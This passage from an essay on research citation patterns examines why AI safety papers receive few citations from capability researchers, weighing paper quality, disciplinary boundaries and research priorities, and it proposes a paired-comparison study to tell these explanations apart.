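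Reviewers may also select for qualities other than influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that review scores at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 did not predict how much a paper changed the direction of later research. It suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. At NeurIPS 2014, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence guess that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers. If so, clear writing might increase a safety paper's citations more than a higher quality score would.

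Authors seem to judge their own work better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers with several ICML submissions to rank them by quality. The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Among accepted papers, the averages were 27.4 and 13.8. When Su and colleagues grouped the same authors' accepted papers by final review score instead, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, and the difference was not statistically significant.

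This is better evidence that quality matters, because comparing papers by the same person removes most of the effect of fame. But a few papers account for much of the gap. Among accepted papers, the most-cited quarter of those that authors ranked highest had at least 21 citations each, compared with at least 15 for the most-cited quarter of those they ranked lowest. Authors may also have ranked papers by how popular they expected them to be, or promoted their favourites more. Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citation and for how early a preprint appeared, but not for every kind of promotion.

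None of these studies compares safety papers with capability papers. Hoepner and colleagues came closest by separating ICLR 2023 papers by subject. In "Social Aspects of ML", the category nearest to safety, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.198, compared with 0.168 for the whole conference. The category had only 93 papers, so that difference means very little.

### Citation across disciplines

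Research communities cite themselves more than chance would predict, even when they all work on capability. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) studied citations within and between language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have by choosing at random from all three. Nearly all citation between communities was well below the random level, and language processing and vision cited each other least. Capability researchers who neglect safety papers may therefore be treating them much like any other subject outside their own.

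Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, found that language processing had become more inward-looking over four decades. They traced the citations of about 77,000 papers. In 1980, 5% of the field's citations went to its own papers, rising to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. They also measured how widely citations were spread across 23 academic fields:

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₃²)

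Each p is one field's share of the citations. If every citation goes to one field, the diversity is 0. If 80% go to computer science and 10% each to linguistics and mathematics, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The diversity of citations that language-processing papers received fell from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.31 by the end of the study, and the diversity of citations they made fell by 0.18.

Part of this change is ordinary growth. As a field gets larger, it has more of its own work to cite and depends less on its neighbours. In 2022 natural language processing cited itself at the average rate for all 23 fields, so it had caught up with other disciplines more than it had cut itself off from them. But Wahle and colleagues point out that other fields also grew and did not show the same trend.

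These two studies can't show how much of the separation is a problem. A paper on translation may ignore computer vision because none of it is relevant. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) offers a better test because it compares two groups that do nearly the same job. One studies reward models and the other studies evaluation metrics, which score outputs so that people can see how good a model is. Reward models and evaluation metrics are both meant to predict human judgements.

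Despite this, fewer than 10% of the papers each group cited came from the other. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per group for each year from 2021 to 2025 and looked for telltale words, such as "reward" or "metric", in the titles and abstracts of the works those papers cited. The method is rough, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

Gehrmann also checked how well the neglected work performed. He ran a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on a test designed for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On English to Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. On English to German, it scored 68%, against 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for another large model. It did clearly worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. The test's creators had called for more sophisticated methods on its harder questions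 but hadn't tried any existing translation metric.

This is good evidence for the boundaries explanation, because the ignored work was relevant, useful for performance and at least partly better than the alternatives. It also shows neglect by people on the safety side. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper, from OpenAI's alignment team, cites none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation. But useful ideas sometimes cross these boundaries, as when academic researchers took up the logit lens from a forum post.

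### The divide between safety and ethics

Two large studies document a boundary between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. Neither measures how often capability researchers cite safety work.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 83.1% of collaborations in its 6,442 papers were within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 49 would have been between the two, roughly three times as many.

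The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. The study labelled people by keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in its network had papers that matched keywords from both sides. The percentages above don't allow for a mixed group, so the study must have left these authors out or assigned them to one side. Just 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the connections between the two literatures.

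*Mind the Gap!* uses co-authorship instead of citations because citations are noisy and because their one-way direction makes it harder to measure how far apart two communities are. But that direction is essential for studying uptake, since the inventor of a safety method may never cite the capability researchers who use it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of safety labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the papers with available text, 95.4% scored below 3 on both, which the researchers counted as disengaged.

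Disengaged papers include those that mention the other field only in passing. The share that never mention it at all is 75% for ethics papers and 60% for safety papers. The scoring was also fairly subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

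Most papers on any subject have no reason to discuss their field's relationship with another, which makes a rate of 95.4% less surprising. A safety paper on defending an image classifier can be good without mentioning fairness. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness to attacks, compared with none of the 59 papers that truly combined the two fields' concerns. Topic therefore explains some of the disengagement, although the two fields also share several problems, including how to explain models' outputs and how to learn people's values.

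Even if safety and ethics researchers rarely engage with each other despite both wanting to prevent harm, capability researchers don't necessarily engage with safety even less, because safety and capability researchers often work for the same companies and attend the same conferences.

### Whether safety research should help capability researchers

The general evidence for the priorities explanation is weaker. Hoepner and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two language-processing papers had more citations. It was right 61.5% of the time when given only a short statement of each paper's hypothesis, and 65.1% when given the experiments and results. They suggest that researchers cite impressive results more. But the program did just as well with the introductions (65.5%), so it may have improved because it had more text. The clearest support comes from individual methods, such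 as RLHF.

If priorities are the cause, low citation isn't necessarily a failure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety research should make AI safer without making it generally more capable. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Other people are already working hard on capability, so safety researchers add most by improving what general progress would not.

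Suppose an image classifier labels 76% of pictures correctly and detects 80% of unusual inputs, such as pictures unlike its training data. Method B raises detection to 90% and leaves accuracy at 76%. Method C also raises detection to 90%, but raises accuracy to 82% as well. If ordinary classifiers with 82% accuracy already detect 89% of unusual inputs, C has improved safety by only one percentage point more than normal progress would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's gain in accuracy a "capabilities externality". They recommend that safety researchers measure how their methods affect both safety and capabilities, and that more cautious researchers choose methods like B.

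They apply this to popular safety goals too, since users prefer smarter models and a model can become more truthful just by learning more facts. They favor work on honesty and on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will produce stronger models anyway. Others say that a well-intentioned team must build powerful AI before its competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

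If safety researchers follow this advice, capability researchers will have little reason to use their methods. Someone trying to raise accuracy from 76% to 82% gains nothing from Method B. A low rate of method citations from capability papers is therefore to be expected, and in a sense intended, because a method that capability researchers eagerly adopt has probably made models more capable.

The opposing view is that safety research protects no one if it goes unused. Developers under commercial pressure may never adopt a method that takes up their time and brings no improvement their customers notice. On this view, a safety method that also makes models more useful has a great advantage, because developers will adopt it voluntarily. It may be worth accepting some gain in capability to get safety methods used.

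Hendrycks and Mazeika also want people to use safety research eventually. They suggest making safety features cheaper so that future developers will include more of them, and keeping tested ideas ready for a crisis, when decision-makers may want them. They hope safety and capability researchers will cooperate, as security engineers do with other software engineers. So their argument is a better defense of low citation by capability researchers than of low use by developers.

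The disagreement is mostly about what would make developers adopt a method that doesn't help them commercially. If regulation or a serious accident will probably make them adopt it, it makes sense to have methods ready that nobody cites today. If not, research that developers can use now looks more valuable. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves point out a drawback of waiting, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A method that goes unused until a crisis may not fit the systems that exist by then.

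### A study that could separate the explanations

A research team could test the three explanations together by pairing each safety paper with a capability paper from the same year. The two papers should be similar in subject, number of authors and how well known those authors are, and both should come from companies or both from universities. The safety papers should include preprints, workshop papers and forum posts as well as conference papers, since otherwise the team couldn't measure the effect of venue.

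For each paper, the team would need four measurements:

- C, the number of citations from capability papers in the first two years, excluding the authors' own.
- Q, the average quality rating from experts who see the paper without its authors, venue or date.
- V, which is 1 if the paper appeared at a main machine-learning conference and 0 if it didn't.
- P, how much the paper's method improves an ordinary model on standard capability tests.

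With s for the safety paper and c for the capability paper, the team could then fit this equation to all the pairs:

log[(1 + C_s) ÷ (1 + C_c)] = g + q(Q_s − Q_c) + v(V_s − V_c) + p(P_s − P_c)

The fitted numbers q, v and p measure how strongly quality, venue and performance affect citations, and g is the gap that those three factors don't explain. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

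Suppose the safety papers typically get half as many citations, so that the average of the left-hand side is about −0.69. In the fitted equation, lower quality might account for −0.10 of this, venue for −0.20 and smaller performance benefits for −0.30, leaving −0.09 unexplained. Converting these from logarithms gives citation reductions of about 10% for quality, 18% for venue, 26% for performance and 9% for everything else. Priorities would then matter most, but fixing the other problems would still help.

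Experts should rate rigour and clarity separately from importance. A capability researcher might give a sound safety paper a low overall score just because the topic seems unimportant to them, and a difference in priorities would then look like a difference in quality. Using raters from both communities would help reveal such cases, since they should mostly agree about rigour even if they disagree about importance.

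The study would also need many ratings. Doubling the number of reviewers on each NeurIPS 2014 committee should raise the correlation between the committees' average scores from 0.55 to about 0.71, and tripling it should raise the correlation to 0.79. The study would need about 7,000 reviews to get six ratings per paper, even if it paired only the 585 safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2024. An easier check would be to ask people who have written both safety and capability papers to rank their own work, as Su and colleagues did. If capability researchers mostly cite the capability papers even when the people who wrote both rank their safety papers higher, quality is unlikely to be the reason.

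Venue is hard to separate from quality because conferences try to accept the better papers. But reviewers are inconsistent, so acceptance is partly luck for papers with borderline scores. The team could therefore compare safety papers that were narrowly accepted with those that were narrowly rejected and appeared elsewhere. Vocabulary would be easier to test with an experiment. The team could write two abstracts for the same paper, one in the language of safety forums and one in the language of machine-learning conferences. They could then show each capability researcher one of the two at random and ask whether they would open the paper.

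The team would also have to ask a sample of capability researchers whether they knew particular safety papers, what they thought of them and whether they had any use for them. Citation data can't show whether researchers never saw a paper or read and admired it but didn't cite it.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Safety papers get lower blind ratings for rigour, and most of the gap disappears between papers with equal ratings | Quality |
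| Ratings are similar, but safety papers get more citations from capability researchers at machine-learning conferences or in familiar vocabulary | Boundaries |
| Only safety papers that improve performance get as many citations as capability papers, and researchers know and respect the others but don't cite them | Priorities |
| A large gap remains after all the adjustments | Something else, such as the reputation of safety research |

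Performance benefit would be the hardest of the four to measure. The team would have to run each method on the same models, because papers tend to report the tests on which their methods do best. Some safety papers offer only a warning or a proof, with no method to run. Counting their benefit as zero would be fair if priorities depend on immediate results, but it would miss cases like the research on induction heads, which didn't change any model directly but helped other people design better ones.
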